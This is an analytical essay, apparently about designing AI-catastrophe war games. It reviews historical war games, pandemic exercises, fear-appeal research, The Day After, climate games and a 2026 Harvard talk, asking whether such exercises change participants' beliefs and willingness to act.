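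About 65% described their involvement as extreme or intense. When the researchers asked how playing would affect a decision-maker who later faced a similar crisis, about 77% expected that person to see more options and 4% expected fewer. These are people's opinions of an experience they had mostly enjoyed. For a more objective test, the researchers took 14 questions from the first eight games, such as whether an event was likely or what the US government would do, and compared the answers of people who had played the relevant game with everyone else's. If Levine was right, players should have leaned towards whatever had happened in their own game. The table shows five of the questions.

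| What happened in the game | Its players who thought it likely | Other respondents who did |
|---|---|---|
| War in Angola sets off upheaval across Black Africa | 8 of 8 | 34 of 62 |
| The US acts alone to help Israel while also going to the UN | 5 of 7 | 13 of 56 |
| The Soviet Union and China draw together over Burma | 6 of 14 | 16 of 54 |
| The US and China clash in Vietnam | 7 of 8 | 56 of 63 |
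| US and Soviet forces both intervene in Iran | 0 of 8 | 12 of 60 |

Barringer and Whaley found no significant differences and concluded that playing does not narrow a person's choices. They put the probability that the Angola gap was due to chance at 15%, but under an exact test on the same answers, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The figure for Israel is about the same. With 14 questions, one such result would appear by chance roughly one time in four. Two are harder to dismiss as chance, although the Iran players leaned the other way.

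So the survey supports Levine slightly more than its authors thought. It can't settle the matter, because nobody assigned players to games at random. Bloomfield's team had invited about two-fifths of the respondents as experts on a region, and specialists on Africa who joined the Angola game may have feared a wider war before they arrived. The survey also doesn't show whether play narrows people's choices, because its questions were about which outcome or policy was most likely, not how many a person would consider.

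The survey also gives some reason to doubt that players learned much that was new. Barringer and Whaley concluded that a game mostly makes people more aware of things they already know, and that what they learn depends on what they were thinking about when they came. Academics, for example, rated the games most highly for teaching, while State Department officials rated them most highly for planning policy. If AI exercises work the same way, officials who are already worried about China will mainly sharpen their thinking about China.

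Participants gave all these answers after playing, in some cases six years later. No one seems to have published a survey of officials that used the same questions before and after a war game. The En-ROADS study of decision-makers did this, but for a climate simulation.

### Reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Historians have better records of what officials did in war games than of what they thought. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly used declassified records of Cold War games to study why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Pauly found that players held back partly because they feared retaliation, and also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's early games, players used nuclear weapons in only two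 of Pauly's 26 games, played between 1958 and 1972. Senior officials and experts were more reluctant to use them than other players, so experiments on undergraduates may not predict how cabinet secretaries would act.

Pauly's result concerns how players behaved during the games and doesn't show that the games made anyone more cautious. A general who refuses to launch may have decided before the game never to do so, may be playing a president thought to be cautious, or may want to avoid looking reckless in front of colleagues. Showing a change of belief would have required asking the general's opinion before the game and again some weeks later. RAND's *Day After* AGI exercises also don't show whether participants' beliefs changed.

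W. P. Davison, who worked at RAND and later ran a crisis game at MIT, believed that playing changed people. He observed that players who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions. He also observed that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. One MIT student, a staunch Democrat, played the United States and said at the end that he sympathised for the first time with John Foster Dulles, the Republican Secretary of State.

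The MIT players' reports only partly fit this. In Barringer and Whaley's survey, 32% said they had been more willing to take risks in the game than they would have expected, and 12% said they had been less willing. Bloomfield compared leaving a game to waking from a vivid dream, whose emotions take time to wear off. If the emotions do wear off, a player's remark at the closing session is weak evidence of how that player will vote a year later.

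*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* suggests that a game's design affects how cautious its players are. In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built a "Cold War Game". In the mathematicians' version, the victim of a hydrogen-bomb attack lost fixed shares of its wealth, people and forces, in one case 50%, 30% and 30%. In one session, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player running an invented Middle East then occupied both countries. No player used a nuclear weapon in the social scientists' version, which they ran four times, with experts playing governments and three senior diplomats joining the last round.

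According to the history, players behaved differently in the second game because its realism made them feel how serious their decisions were. But the two games also differed in their rules, their players and how much each side could see of the other's moves, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism. If the history is right, a game in which an AI catastrophe only means losing a turn may teach players to risk one.

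### Vietnam: a warning that leaders dismissed

In 1964, while the Johnson administration was deciding whether to escalate the war in Vietnam, the Pentagon ran two war games called Sigma. The first had three teams of about 15 players, who each made two moves, and referees judged the results, according to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Game Outline*. Few war games have had such senior participants. The Hoover Institution lists as players McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that summer; and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

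The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider explains in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* that the first game pointed to a war lasting years, with more than 500,000 American soldiers in Southeast Asia and no victory over the Vietcong. LeMay, who favoured strategic bombing, complained that the referees had underrated it. Supporters of gradual escalation disliked the result too. Another game in September produced much the same result. Kempster (1985) reported in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team in the late-summer game, a few months before the sustained bombing of North Vietnam began. American troop numbers in Vietnam later peaked at over 540,000.

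Sigma was right, and people who could change policy saw the game, but the Hoover Institution finds little evidence that it influenced American policy. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* reports that LeMay, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, all railed against the games. McNamara thought they gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage.

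These men can't fairly be blamed for ignoring a correct forecast, because they could not have known in 1964 that it was correct. LeMay's complaint could reasonably be made about any refereed game. Someone had simply decided how much damage the bombs would do and how Hanoi would respond, and if he distrusted those decisions, he had no reason to trust the results. A Horse of Peas (2009) makes a fairer criticism, which is that policymakers are right to be sceptical of a game's predictions, but these ones could have used the games to re-examine their assumptions and did not. LeMay could have asked what evidence would show that bombing was failing, and watched for it in 1965.

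The escalation also doesn't show that every player dismissed the result. A player might have left convinced that the war would go badly and still have supported it, because abandoning South Vietnam looked worse. Others might have changed their minds and lost the argument. President Johnson also had to be persuaded, and the two games could reach him only through his advisers. Any AI exercise that judges its influence by the number of senior guests has the same problem, because it could change the mind of everyone in the room and the person who decides may not be there.

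### Proud Prophet and the doctrine of limited nuclear war

Proud Prophet is the usual example of a war game that changed policy. According to an archive record at the Hoover Institution, the National Defense University in Washington ran it in June 1983 with participants from the State Department, the CIA and many of the regional military commands, plus an officer nominated by each service chief. In the usual account, a simulated conflict with the Soviet Union escalated into all-out nuclear war despite attempts to limit it, and senior officials then stopped believing that a nuclear war could be kept limited.

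The story is hard to check. Information about the game remains scarce, and the Defense Department heavily redacted the official report before releasing it, according to the Army War College's War Room. Historians can use what survives to discuss the game's aims and players, but not to compare what Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, believed in May with what he believed in July.

Policy was also changing before Proud Prophet was played in June 1983. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* quotes an earlier presidential directive that called for the ability "to sustain protracted nuclear conflict", which caused alarm when related Pentagon plans leaked to the press. President Reagan said publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. A directive he signed in January 1983, five months before the game, stressed deterring the Soviet Union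 from starting a war at all. The game may still have persuaded officials who had not taken the President's words seriously, or given doubters something to cite. But we would expect a change in tone after June 1983 even if the game had never happened.

Weinberger's department also helped to shape the test. According to the archive record, the university built selected issues of interest to him into the scenario. This is a sensible way to make a game useful to a busy minister, but it also means that the game concerned questions he was already asking, so a later change in his answers would not show that the game had raised those questions.

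### Crimson Contagion: gaps that everyone could see

A crisis exercise can find real problems but come too late to fix them, or reach people who can't. In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about a flu pandemic. The City of Chicago (2019) lists four events: a tabletop exercise for HHS staff in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a seminar for federal agencies in May and the main exercise from 13 to 16 August. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu from China, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost.

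According to a summary on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the government lacked the money to respond to a severe pandemic, participants were unsure which federal agency did what, and HHS struggled to give hospitals accurate information. After Covid-19 arrived, HuffPost, relaying an investigation by *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the exercise's lessons.

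The dates make that charge less damning for the exercise. The August event ended about four and a half months before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak, on 30 December. HHS dated its draft report October 2019, and *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) came out in January, when the virus was already spreading. An agency can rewrite a contact list in four months, but new laws and funding have to go through Congress.

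Lack of time is only a partial excuse, because officials and experts had warned of planning deficiencies for decades, according to the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022). A civil servant who left Crimson Contagion certain that the country was unprepared may have been just as certain the year before. If so, the exercise could have been accurate, vivid and well attended without changing anyone's mind, because participants already knew about the problem and lacked the money and authority to fix it.

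The written record is unreliable here too. Agencies that fund emergency preparedness often require a report after each exercise, but the National Academies note that there is no standard method for writing one and that worries about legal liability hinder candour. A well-prepared state with an honest office may therefore produce a more critical report than a state whose office is afraid of being sued.

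### Taiwan: recommendations five weeks later

The closest link between a game and a decision comes from Congress. On 19 April 2023, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party simulated a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2027 with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the game, China first struck American positions in Okinawa and Guam, according to the committee's *Congress Simulates Attack on Taiwan by Chinese Communist Party* (2023). The American side sank 80 Chinese ships in six days. But it ran out of critical munitions within a week, according to the Washington Examiner's *House's China select committee adopts recommendations on Taiwan and Uyghurs*, and 80,000 Chinese troops reached the island.

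Five weeks later the committee adopted ten recommendations, with only Andy Kim voting against. Defense News' *China committee wants Congress to establish a Taiwan weapons stockpile* (2023) says that the committee drafted them in response to the game and hoped to get them into the annual defence bill. According to the Examiner, the shortage of munitions prompted some of the recommendations, and the committee wanted larger stocks of long-range missiles. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Ten for Taiwan* (2023) finds that resupplying the island in a crisis would be difficult and that American bases in the region need strengthening.

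The timing fits and the members themselves credited the game, which is stronger evidence of influence than exists for Sigma or Crimson Contagion. But much of the programme was older than the game. The day after the game, the committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said that the United States should arm Taiwan "to the teeth" and clear a $19 billion backlog of weapons it had already promised, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *U.S. Reps. Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi lead committee members in wargame on CCP invasion*. The committee did not need a game to discover the backlog, and *Ten for Taiwan* itself describes deterring an attack on the island as central to the committee's mandate.

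The game may have affected how strongly members felt, which items came first, or how quickly they agreed. Those effects would matter in a legislature, where many sensible proposals wait for years. A historian could look for them by comparing the ten recommendations with bills the same members had sponsored before April 2023. A recommendation that first appears in May may reflect the game's influence. The evidence would be weaker if the think tank had already recommended the same thing, since the game would then be a way of delivering its advice.

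Even if the game clearly changed the recommendations, that would not show they were wise. The members watched a scenario that started with an invasion already under way, in a year the organisers had chosen. This gave them good reason to ask how the United States could fight better, but less reason to ask how likely an invasion was or whether more weapons would make China more willing to attack. Gallagher called the game a "terrifying result of deterrence failure", as though the failure were a finding, but it was an assumption of the scenario.

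### Which games people remember

RAND's promotional brochure *A focus on gaming for research* traces the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a RAND game in 1961. The two governments set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The game may well have produced the idea, but the crisis also gave other people reason to think of it. RAND sells games, so it has an incentive to feature its most favourable example in the brochure.

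Suppose governments hold 100 war games, each ending with a recommendation. In 20 cases, policy changes as recommended within two years, but it would have done so without the game. Participants remember those 20 and tell historians about them. Every famous game then seems to have changed policy, although none did. A researcher could see that policy changed just as often without a game only by comparing all 100 with similar policy questions on which nobody held one.

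Games that failed to change policy can become famous too, as Sigma did, but usually because events proved them right. If a game forecasts something that never happens and everyone ignores it, there is nothing to write about. If officials act on a mistaken game, its organisers have little reason to publicise it. The games people remember are therefore more accurate, on average, than war games as a whole.

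Sponsors add to the problem because they tend to pay for games about dangers they already take seriously. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) measures a game's usefulness partly by whether the sponsor accepts it as valid and whether people act on it in a way that affects national security. It notes that usefulness can be negative. By the first measure alone, however, LeMay's objections would count against Sigma, and a game that confirmed his belief in bombing would rate well.

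RAND has made one useful attempt to review games that did not match later events. For years its researchers had run exercises about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. After Russian forces performed relatively poorly in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, asked the people who designed and ran the games why Russian forces had fared differently in them. Ukraine differs from the Baltics, so the mismatch doesn't prove the games wrong. But an official who played in one before 2022 might have overestimated the Russian army as a result, and could not have discovered the error from the game.

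## Fear, hope and fatalism after playing, watching or hearing about catastrophe

An official frightened by an AI exercise may press for new rules or may decide that nobody can change the outcome. War game records rarely show which response followed. Researchers know more about how people responded to health warnings, a television film about nuclear war and climate games, and a few have begun to ask similar questions about AI.

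### Four reactions that are easy to confuse

Someone can dread an AI takeover without expecting one, or expect one and feel calm. The table pairs each reaction with a statement that a person who has it might agree with.

| Reaction | Statement about an AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Fear | "Thinking about it frightens me." |
| Pessimism | "It will probably happen." |
| Helplessness | "There is nothing I can do about it." |
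| Fatalism | "There is nothing anyone can do about it." |

During the Cold War, some Americans felt fear, hope or fatalism about nuclear war without the other two. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of what people thought about such a war. Anti-nuclear activists believed that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody could expect to survive one. Some studies found them more worried than other people but less hopeless. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed they couldn't prevent a war but could live through it. They thought war fairly likely but reported little worry. Another group, whom one research team called altruistic fatalists, thought war quite possible and impossible to prevent, so they meant to do good in the meantime. They also reported little anxiety.

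A questionnaire that measured only fear would have identified the activists, who were trying to prevent a war, but missed the fatalists. Likewise, a player's level of fear after an AI game doesn't reliably show whether they have given up, since even a calm player may have done so.

The climate game studies also mix these reactions. World Climate's hope scale averages how hopeful players feel with how empowered they feel. A player who feels very hopeful but not at all empowered, perhaps because they trust governments to solve the problem, gets the same middling score as someone who feels moderately hopeful and moderately empowered.

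### When a threat leads to action

Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, proposed the extended parallel process model, one of the most widely used theories of how people respond to frightening messages. People first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems slight. If it alarms them, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they think it would and they could, they try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, they try to control their fear. They do this by distancing themselves emotionally from the risk or denying it, according to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*.

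Efficacy therefore has two parts. For AI, a player has to judge whether inspecting data centres would prevent a takeover, and whether people like the player could get governments to inspect them. A player might be sure that inspections would work but have no hope of bringing them about. The theory implies that players of a terrifying game in which nothing the humans try could work will mostly learn to stop thinking about AI.

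*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested this theory and several others by combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared a frightening message with a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. Messages worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was effective or that people could manage it, as Witte's theory predicts.

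Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for a stronger version of the theory, which holds that frightening messages backfire without an efficacy statement. Messages without one were less effective but not harmful, and the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. They also found no sign that very frightening messages did worse than moderately frightening ones.

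Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how frightened people felt. The results therefore show the effects of messages designed to frighten, but provide less evidence on whether people who give up are controlling their fear, as Witte thought.

In a later analysis of 158 comparisons, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) looked separately at telling people that an action works and telling them that they can do it. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.35 when they said the action worked and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it did. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference (0.29 with the statement and 0.31 without). If this applies to AI, an organiser should spend the time explaining why a policy would work instead of telling players that they can make a difference. But almost no experiments had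 varied the two kinds of statement separately, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a smaller and stricter analysis, is less reassuring about whether threats backfire. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour, not just intentions, and six qualified. Adding a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and adding efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (0.71).

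"Only" here means that the other two effects were not statistically significant, and they can't both have been zero. People who received both a threat and efficacy information end up in the same place whichever we add first, so roughly

effect of threat alone + 0.71 = effect of efficacy alone + 0.31.

Efficacy alone must therefore have done better than threat alone by about 0.40. Perhaps efficacy information helped people who felt no threat, or perhaps threat without efficacy made people less likely to protect themselves, a backfire effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find. Six experiments are too few to tell which explanation is right. Peters and colleagues advise using threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that they raise efficacy.

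Few studies measure behaviour, even where doing so would be easy. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

This research is an uncertain guide to AI because most of the messages concerned personal health. A smoker can quit and a traveller can get a vaccine, but nobody can protect themselves from an AI takeover by acting alone, and a game that ends in one may not recommend anything. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for those about the environment or society, which are closer to AI. The lower figure comes from only 11 comparisons, but it suggests that the average for all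 frightening messages overstates the effect to expect for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found larger effects when the message asked people to do something once rather than repeatedly. A player who leaves an AI game willing to sign a petition may not be willing to campaign for years.

### What The Day After did to its viewers

In November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its aftermath. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that more than 80 million Americans watched it and that many expected it to turn the public against the arms race. Dozens of researchers surveyed people before and after the broadcast, so the film is probably the best-studied attempt to change minds by showing a catastrophe.

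In the studies that Fiske reviewed, viewers came to expect that a nuclear war would leave fewer survivors, less food and medical care, and less chance of rebuilding the country. Some also felt more worried. Viewers thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded within several weeks.

Their views on policy did not change. Studies repeatedly found no effect on support for arms control or defence spending, or on trust in the government's handling of war and peace. Fiske points out that the film did not discuss policy or whether political action would work. The film could also hardly persuade people who already agreed with the activists, and 77% of Americans supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union froze its own.

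Researchers disagree about whether the film made people feel powerless. Fiske's review found no effect on people's sense of political efficacy. But in *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that people had a lower sense of personal efficacy, thought they were less likely to survive a war, and had less desire to survive one. Yet people were also more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

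People can feel less effective and still be readier to act if the problem matters more to them. Suppose someone's willingness to write to Congress depends on how much a letter might help multiplied by how much they care. If the first falls by a fifth and the second rises by half, willingness becomes

0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2

times what it was. So a fall in efficacy after an AI game would not prove that the game had discouraged people from acting, and organisers would need to measure both.

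The intentions led to little action. Fiske found that people did not flood Congress, the White House or the newspapers with letters. Some called anti-nuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. James Steyaert had predicted that viewers would become less willing to act because the film frightened them without showing a remedy. *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) tested this with 63 students who answered questions before and after the film, and another 316 who had not seen it. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while those who hadn't watched became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. These changes in attitude are weak evidence about whether fear without a remedy stops people from acting.

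Non-viewers' answers also changed in Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, many in the same direction as viewers'. The non-viewers had heard about the film from newspapers, friends and a heated public argument. Surveying only viewers would have made the film itself seem responsible for changes that the publicity probably helped to cause. But the difference between viewers and non-viewers leaves out any effect the film had through that publicity. Researchers would have the same problem studying an AI game that made the news.

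Frightening stories can also increase support for people the storyteller didn't intend to help. Crossen and colleagues surveyed random national samples by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. Opinions on nuclear weapons were unchanged, but support rose for President Reagan, whose government was building more of them. They attribute this to the tendency to rally round a leader in a crisis. Someone frightened by an AI takeover in a game might likewise want to slow the technology down, or to trust whoever says they have it under control.

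Fiske's explanation is that the film made nuclear war more prominent in people's minds, and that thinking about an issue strengthens whatever reaction a person already has. If so, an AI game would lead people inclined to act to do more, and make people inclined to despair more fatalistic. The average answer might not change, but answers would vary more, as players' hope scores did after World Climate.

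### Keep Cool and optimism about cooperation

Viewers of *The Day After* could do nothing about the war, whereas players of *Keep Cool*, a German board game about climate politics, can prevent the disaster, though only by cooperating. As Koltermann describes the rules in *Spielen für den Klimaschutz* (2019), three to six players represent countries or groups of countries and build factories, choosing between cheap ones that warm the climate and clean ones that cost more at first. Warming makes natural disasters more likely and more severe. Each player pursues their own economic and political goals, but everyone loses if warming reaches 2°C.

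The rules of *Keep Cool* tempt players to let others pay for a safe climate, much as AI race games tempt them to neglect safety. Even so, players in the best-known study of the game became more optimistic about future international climate policy and felt more personally responsible for tackling climate change, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. The effects were stronger among those whose roles in the game harmed the climate. Klaus Eisenack, who designed the game, and Jasper Meya questioned 200 Germans aged 13 to 16 before and after they played.

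Koltermann's thesis compares answers from an earlier study by Meya with those of a new group of children and adults. After playing, the share who expected an effective international climate agreement rose from 24% to 31% in Meya's study and from 17% to 29% in Koltermann's. But players hardly changed their minds about whether climate change continues because every country thinks only of itself. They seem to have become more hopeful about a treaty without thinking better of governments. Perhaps they saw that even selfish players have a reason to make a deal if everyone loses without one.

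Players reached this view even though they came to rate each other as less cooperative. Koltermann's groups played the game up to three times. After the first board game, players rated the others 3.4 for cooperation on a scale from 1 (very selfish) to 4 (very cooperative), and after the third they rated them 1.9. The share who said they had set aside their own views on the climate to win rose from 20% in the second game to 53% in the third.

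This is some of the closest evidence on whether playing an AI race makes a race seem inevitable, and it is mildly encouraging. A player can compete ruthlessly in a game and still expect real governments to cooperate. But neither study had a comparison group, and teenagers may want to sound hopeful in front of a researcher. Climate diplomacy has also produced treaties that players can remember, while someone playing an AI game has fewer such examples.

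### Endings that players can and cannot change

World Climate and Muradova and Beauvais's climate story differ in whether players can avert the disaster.

| | World Climate | Climate story |
|---|---|---|
| Can players avert the disaster? | Yes, by making stronger pledges | No |
| How they play | In a group, with a facilitator and a debrief | Alone, in under 20 minutes |
| Comparison | The same players before and after | Players of a placebo game |
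| Hope or helplessness | Slightly more hopeful afterwards | More helpless during the game |
| Willingness to act | Slightly higher | No clear change in petition signing |

The results fit Witte's theory well. World Climate frightens players and then lets them find something that works, while the climate story only frightens its audience. On this evidence, an organiser could reasonably choose World Climate's design, since giving players a second chance is easy.

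The evidence is only suggestive, because the two games differ in every row of the table. World Climate's players may have become more hopeful because they enjoyed working together for two hours, and they might have become just as hopeful if their last pledges had failed. The measures also differ. The climate story's players rated how helpless they had felt during the game, while World Climate's players rated how hopeful they felt about climate change afterwards.

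Koltermann came closer to changing only the ending, by comparing two versions of *Keep Cool*. In the board version, players can cool the climate again, for instance by planting forests. In the online version, warming is permanent. On a set of questions about hope, calm, worry and fear, 32% of the board players' answers became more positive and 20% became more negative. Among the online players' answers, 26% became more positive and 26% more negative. This fits the idea that people stay more hopeful when recovery is possible. But the online game also allows many more players and seemed to make natural disasters hit harder. The study was also so small that a handful of people could have produced the difference, and its scoring treated greater fear as greater pessimism.

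World Climate players reported both more alarm and more collective efficacy in interviews, but these interviews are weaker evidence than they look. According to UMass Lowell, the researchers interviewed only 12 students and had invited those whose sense of urgency had risen most. The interviews took place by phone between two weeks and nine months after the game, and students whom it had left in despair might well have declined to take part.

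A happy ending is also useful only if it is realistic. World Climate's players base their hope on a tested model, but if a facilitator decides the outcome of an AI game, its players may leave with unfounded hope or despair. To avoid this, an organiser could tell players which assumption decided the ending and how the game would have ended under the opposite assumption.

### An hour at Harvard

The clearest measurement of how a frightening message about AI affects people's estimates comes from the Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions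 for 13 minutes.

Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares matched, 54 gave the same estimate of catastrophe before and after, 29 raised theirs and 6 lowered theirs. The effect depended heavily on how much participants already knew.

| Had heard about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
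| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The rise in the median overstates the evening's effect. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate the averages. A few people near the middle moving up one range could therefore push the median straight from 50% to 70%. The mean, which rose by about 6 points, is a better summary.

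Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people updated their beliefs. They are probably right, but an hour with one persuasive speaker could raise confidence whether or not the speaker was right.

The survey can't show whether the talk made anyone fatalistic, because it had no questions about hope, helplessness or efficacy. Its main question also had respondents assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Suppose one person answers 70% and believes that a treaty would cut the risk to 10%, while another answers 70% and believes that a treaty would make no difference. Only the first has a strong reason to campaign for a treaty, but they would look identical in the results. Asking for estimates both with and without a treaty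 would have distinguished them.

After the event, 85% of the audience strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 73%. This is mild evidence against a large rise in fatalism, because people who thought the outcome was settled would have less reason to agree. But someone could believe that governments should act and still be sure that they won't.

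### Which messages about AI move people

Even a three-minute text seems to alarm people about AI, at least when they are asked directly about its effect. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk and then asked how it had affected them. About 79% said they were more concerned, and a similar share said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People in World Climate gave similarly positive answers when asked directly, although their scores had barely changed from before to after. Twenty of Wilson's readers were friends and family, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison.

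Wilson reports a "medium" effect on concern (f = 0.228), but this figure measures how much the four texts differed from one another, not how much reading any of them changed people. The differences could be due to chance. A story about humanity gradually losing control scored highest and an explanation of how AI systems take goals too literally scored lowest, a ranking worth testing again with more readers.

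People can be alarmed by a message and still not find it a reason to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk slightly higher, in fourth place.

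This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. The ranking therefore doesn't show that messages about extinction put people off. Nobody in the test had to sign or write anything, and participants saw only a sentence or two, whereas a player spends hours with a scenario. Opinion may also have changed since then, at least among people like the forum contributor, for whom a real incident in 2026 made the danger feel concrete.

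Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction fail partly because reminders of death make people defensive, an idea known as terror management theory. Research on frightening messages gives this explanation little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found support for none of them. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that people can't picture losing control of the world the way they can picture losing a job. This is consistent with the weak effects Bigsby and Albarracín found for messages about society. If it is right, a game might help when a slogan doesn't, because it gives players something to picture.

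According to Fiske's review, *The Day After* got people thinking about nuclear war for a few weeks but did not change what they wanted their government to do. This only partly supports Trippenbach and colleagues, who name it among films that mobilised the public and argue that it could do so because people in 1983 remembered the Second World War.

### Resignation about AI

There is less evidence on whether people feel resigned about AI than on whether they are worried about it. The closest is a June 2025 survey, described by Trippenbach and colleagues, of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents tended to see AI and technological change as something that happens to them. About 42% thought AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they do. Among students, 57% said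 they felt daunted by the future.

These answers suggest helplessness more than fatalism. A person who feels that companies impose AI on them may still believe a government could stop the companies, and may be angry enough to demand it. They would agree with the third statement in the table at the start of this section, but not necessarily with the fourth.

Focus groups found a related problem with jobs, the theme that had tested best. People cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom thought of political action as the answer, and many believed it was up to them to retrain. They might have scored high on a general question about efficacy because they felt able to do something, but retraining would not change how anyone develops AI. The survivalists of the 1980s had a similar kind of efficacy. An AI game could address this by letting players discover that no amount of individual preparation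 changes the ending but that some collective measure does, if the designer has good grounds for believing this.

### What a game would have to add to a talk

The Harvard event gives organisers of AI games an awkward standard to meet. A single speaker and a moderator raised an audience's average estimate by about 6 points in an hour. If the people who did not complete both surveys changed as much as those who did, the event produced

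180 people × 6 points = 1,080 points

of movement in total. A game like Adler's has about a dozen players and takes an afternoon. To match that total, it would have to raise each player's estimate by 90 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts above 10%. So if the aim is to raise as many people's estimates as possible, a talk is far cheaper. And since a talk can do it, a rise in players' estimates after a game would not show that playing was responsible.

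A game might still be worthwhile if what people learn from it lasts longer. Pfirman, O'Garra and colleagues, in *"Stickier" learning through gameplay*, compared the Arctic card game with an article. Both taught the effects of climate change about equally well at first, but four weeks later the players remembered more of the new information. The article had done better in O'Garra and colleagues' test of how people pictured the Arctic system, so the game's advantage may apply to facts and not to causal models. Kestin and Soares did not survey their audience again after the evening of the talk. If newcomers' estimates had drifted back down by April, a game whose effects lasted would look much better by comparison.

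A talk also can't easily give people practice. Soares's audience could hear that a treaty might work, but they didn't have to negotiate one, see it fail and try a different version, as World Climate's players do. The studies of frightening messages suggest that believing a remedy would work makes the most difference to whether people act.

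## How to build and test an AI game so that it informs players

Nobody knows what would stop an AI takeover, so a game that lets players practise a remedy can convince them that it would work when it wouldn't. Good design can reduce that danger. The table lists eight design choices and the support for each. "Tested" means researchers have compared people who got the feature with people who didn't, though never in a game about AI catastrophe.

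| Design choice | Support |
|---|---|
| State the premises before play | Merely sensible |
| Let players change the premises | Merely sensible |
| Play the same crisis under rival premises | Suggested by indirect evidence |
| Let choices affect the ending, without promising success | Suggested by indirect evidence |
| Ask for probabilities before and after | Merely sensible |
| Explain the game's rules in the debrief | Tested, with mixed results |
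| Have players explain a different ending | Tested, in laboratory judgments |
| Ask what the rules left out | Merely sensible |

### Premises and endings

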